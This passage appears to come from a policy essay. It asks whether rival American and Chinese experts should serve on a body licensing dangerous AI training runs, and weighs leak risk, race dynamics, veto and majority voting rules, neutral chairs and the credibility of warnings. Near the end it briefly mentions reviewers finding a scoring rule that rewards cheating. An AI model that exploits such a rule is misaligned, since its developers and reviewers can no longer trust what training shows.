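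Governments might not use averages. Daley expects the inspected state to judge access by the worst case, including what a rival's future AI systems might infer from stored data. If the harm from the worst leak is 20, L × S rises to 2 and exclusion looks clearly better. But a government that assumes the worst about leaks should also assume the worst about dangerous runs, which would raise H too.

### One government's loss is the other's gain

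S differs for the United States and China because their interests conflict. If a Chinese reviewer brings home a method from California, the United States loses and China gains. S is therefore negative for Beijing, which would want Chinese reviewers on the team even if they never found a dangerous run. Washington has the same incentive to send Americans to Hangzhou. A body that added up both countries' gains and losses might put S near zero, but neither government would join on that basis.

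Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that no deal is possible if the minimum access that reassures one side exceeds the maximum that is safe for the other. Daley draws on their argument.

As an AI example, suppose China will believe approvals of American runs only if the review team catches at least 75% of dangerous runs, and the United States will accept no more than a 5% chance of a leak. A team that gives rival experts full access catches 80% but has a 10% chance of a leak, and a team without rival experts catches only 60%. If access is divided so that the Chinese expert writes the questions, the team catches 75% with a 2% chance of a leak, which both governments could accept. Dividing access could therefore make an agreement possible as well as less burdensome.

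Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspections after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Their explanation fits the later years better, since they also say that Iraq kept concealing most of its biological weapons programme for years after the war. But their argument suggests that a government might refuse a reviewer it considered dangerous even if its developer were honest.

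A leading state might also share some secrets on purpose. *IAEA Solution* (2022) models a leader that shares part of its technology in return for a rival's restraint, and finds that this can work if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. The United States might therefore accept some leakage to Chinese reviewers as a concession in an agreement.

### Would a leak make the race more dangerous?

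A leak could also change how carefully both countries develop AI. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that can move faster by spending less on safety. The winner uses the technology, and a disaster would harm both. The states compete less if they learn that their abilities are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close. On balance, public knowledge of their abilities reduces risk unless even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

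A reviewer who passes on methods reveals the leader's position and also helps the follower catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents another model, in which a follower in a moderately hostile rivalry uses a risky technology only if it catches up. A leak would then increase the danger, though between bitter rivals it can reduce it.

A little experimental evidence also comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. A leak might therefore make the follower more careful and the leader less so. However, the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses,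 neither of which the researchers had planned, and the players were not running AI companies. The evidence doesn't show whether the race would raise or lower S.

### How voting rules change the result

The example has so far treated the team as making one decision, but the result also depends on how reviewers vote. Suppose each reviewer wrongly refuses one safe run in ten and wrongly approves one dangerous run in five, and their mistakes are independent. The table uses formulas from *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985).

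| Rule | Safe runs approved | Dangerous runs approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 20% |
| Double veto: both of two must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Two of three must approve | 97% | 10% |
| Three of four must approve | 95% | 3% |

If two reviewers each approve 90% of safe runs and either can veto, only 81% of safe runs pass (0.9 × 0.9). With 40 runs a year, the body would wrongly refuse about seven, compared with one if two of three reviewers had to approve.

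Whether the second veto is worth this depends on the runs the two reviewers disagree about. They disagree about 18% of safe runs and 32% of dangerous ones. But because safe runs are much more common, the reviewers disagree about roughly 28 safe runs for every dangerous one. Refusing every run they disagree about therefore makes sense only if approving a dangerous run does more than 28 times as much harm as refusing a safe one.

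Requiring three approvals out of four is better than a double veto on both counts, although it takes twice as many reviewers. An even number is not a problem if the reviewers judge independently. But if two Americans and two Chinese vote as their governments tell them, every disputed run ends in a tie, as often happened in Korea. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* shows how such pressure undermines voting arithmetic, because judges who follow the same orders provide no independent evidence.

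Rules can also change how honest people vote. Under a double veto, a reviewer's refusal matters only if her colleague has approved. Suppose she finds a worrying sign that raises her estimate of the chance of danger from 2% to 14%. If she assumes that her colleague found nothing wrong, her estimate falls to about 3.5%, and she may approve. If he reasons the same way, they may approve a run that worried them both. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed in a model of juries that strategic voting under a unanimity rule can increase both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) defended the rule for juries that can talk before voting and can end in a mistrial. Reviewers could talk too, but rivals might have reasons to mislead each other.

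A rival may also refuse safe runs to slow a competitor. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a single game and finds that sabotage is the dominant strategy for both, although cooperation would bring more growth. Licensing would happen repeatedly, though, so fear of retaliation might restrain both countries. If a rival reviewer still blocked a quarter of the safe runs she would otherwise approve, only 61% of safe runs would pass a double veto. With one reviewer from each leading AI power, a neutral chair and majority voting, 93% would pass.

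Without a licensing body, the least cautious developer could endanger everyone. If the American and Chinese governments each have a veto, the more cautious or more obstructive of the two makes the decision.

A neutral chair helps less if the other two reviewers always vote for their own side, because the chair then decides alone. Some evidence of such voting comes from investment arbitration, where each party usually appoints one arbitrator. Van den Berg (2015), in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent*, discussed a 2009 study in which every separate opinion by a party's appointee came from the losing side's. The study doesn't show how often appointees joined a decision against their own side, so it probably exaggerates their loyalty. But if the other two votes cancelled out and an inexperienced neutral chair missed 40% of dangerous runs, the team would approve 40% of those runs, however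 skilled the other two were.

The two powers would also have to agree on the chair. At the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, the members appointed by the two governments choose the members from third countries, and an outside authority can choose them if the appointees cannot agree. An AI body would need a similar fallback, or either side could stop reviews by rejecting every candidate.

### When a less expert team is worth more

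A correct warning has little value if the government that could stop the run ignores it. Suppose a team that includes experts from a rival country catches 80% of dangerous runs, but the host government acts on only half its warnings because it suspects the rival of trying to slow its developer. That team stops 40% of dangerous runs. A neutral team that catches 60% stops 54% if the government acts on 90% of its warnings. The neutral team does better even before counting the leaks it avoids, which reverses the first result in the worked example.

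With these detection rates, the neutral team stops more dangerous runs whenever the host acts on the expert team's warnings less than three-quarters as often as on the neutral team's. Credibility can't make up for a very weak team, though. If the neutral reviewers caught only 30% of dangerous runs, the expert team would stop more even if the host acted on every neutral warning. A neutral team that missed an obvious danger would also soon lose its credibility.

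A reviewer's credibility also matters less when others can check the evidence. In Iraq, specialists helped identify the calutrons, but photographs of the equipment could persuade people who distrusted the specialists. If a rival expert finds a scoring rule that rewards cheating, the host's engineers can often confirm it by running the code.

The host government will gladly accept an approval that lets its developer proceed, but the rival government has to believe that the run is safe. Brower argues in *The Death of the Two Headed Nightingale* that a losing party is less likely to challenge a tribunal it helped to choose. Similarly, Beijing might doubt an approval of an American run signed only by Swiss and Brazilian reviewers, but accept it if a Chinese expert had signed too. Excluding her could therefore make Beijing less willing to believe an approval, even though it might make Washington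 more willing to heed a warning.
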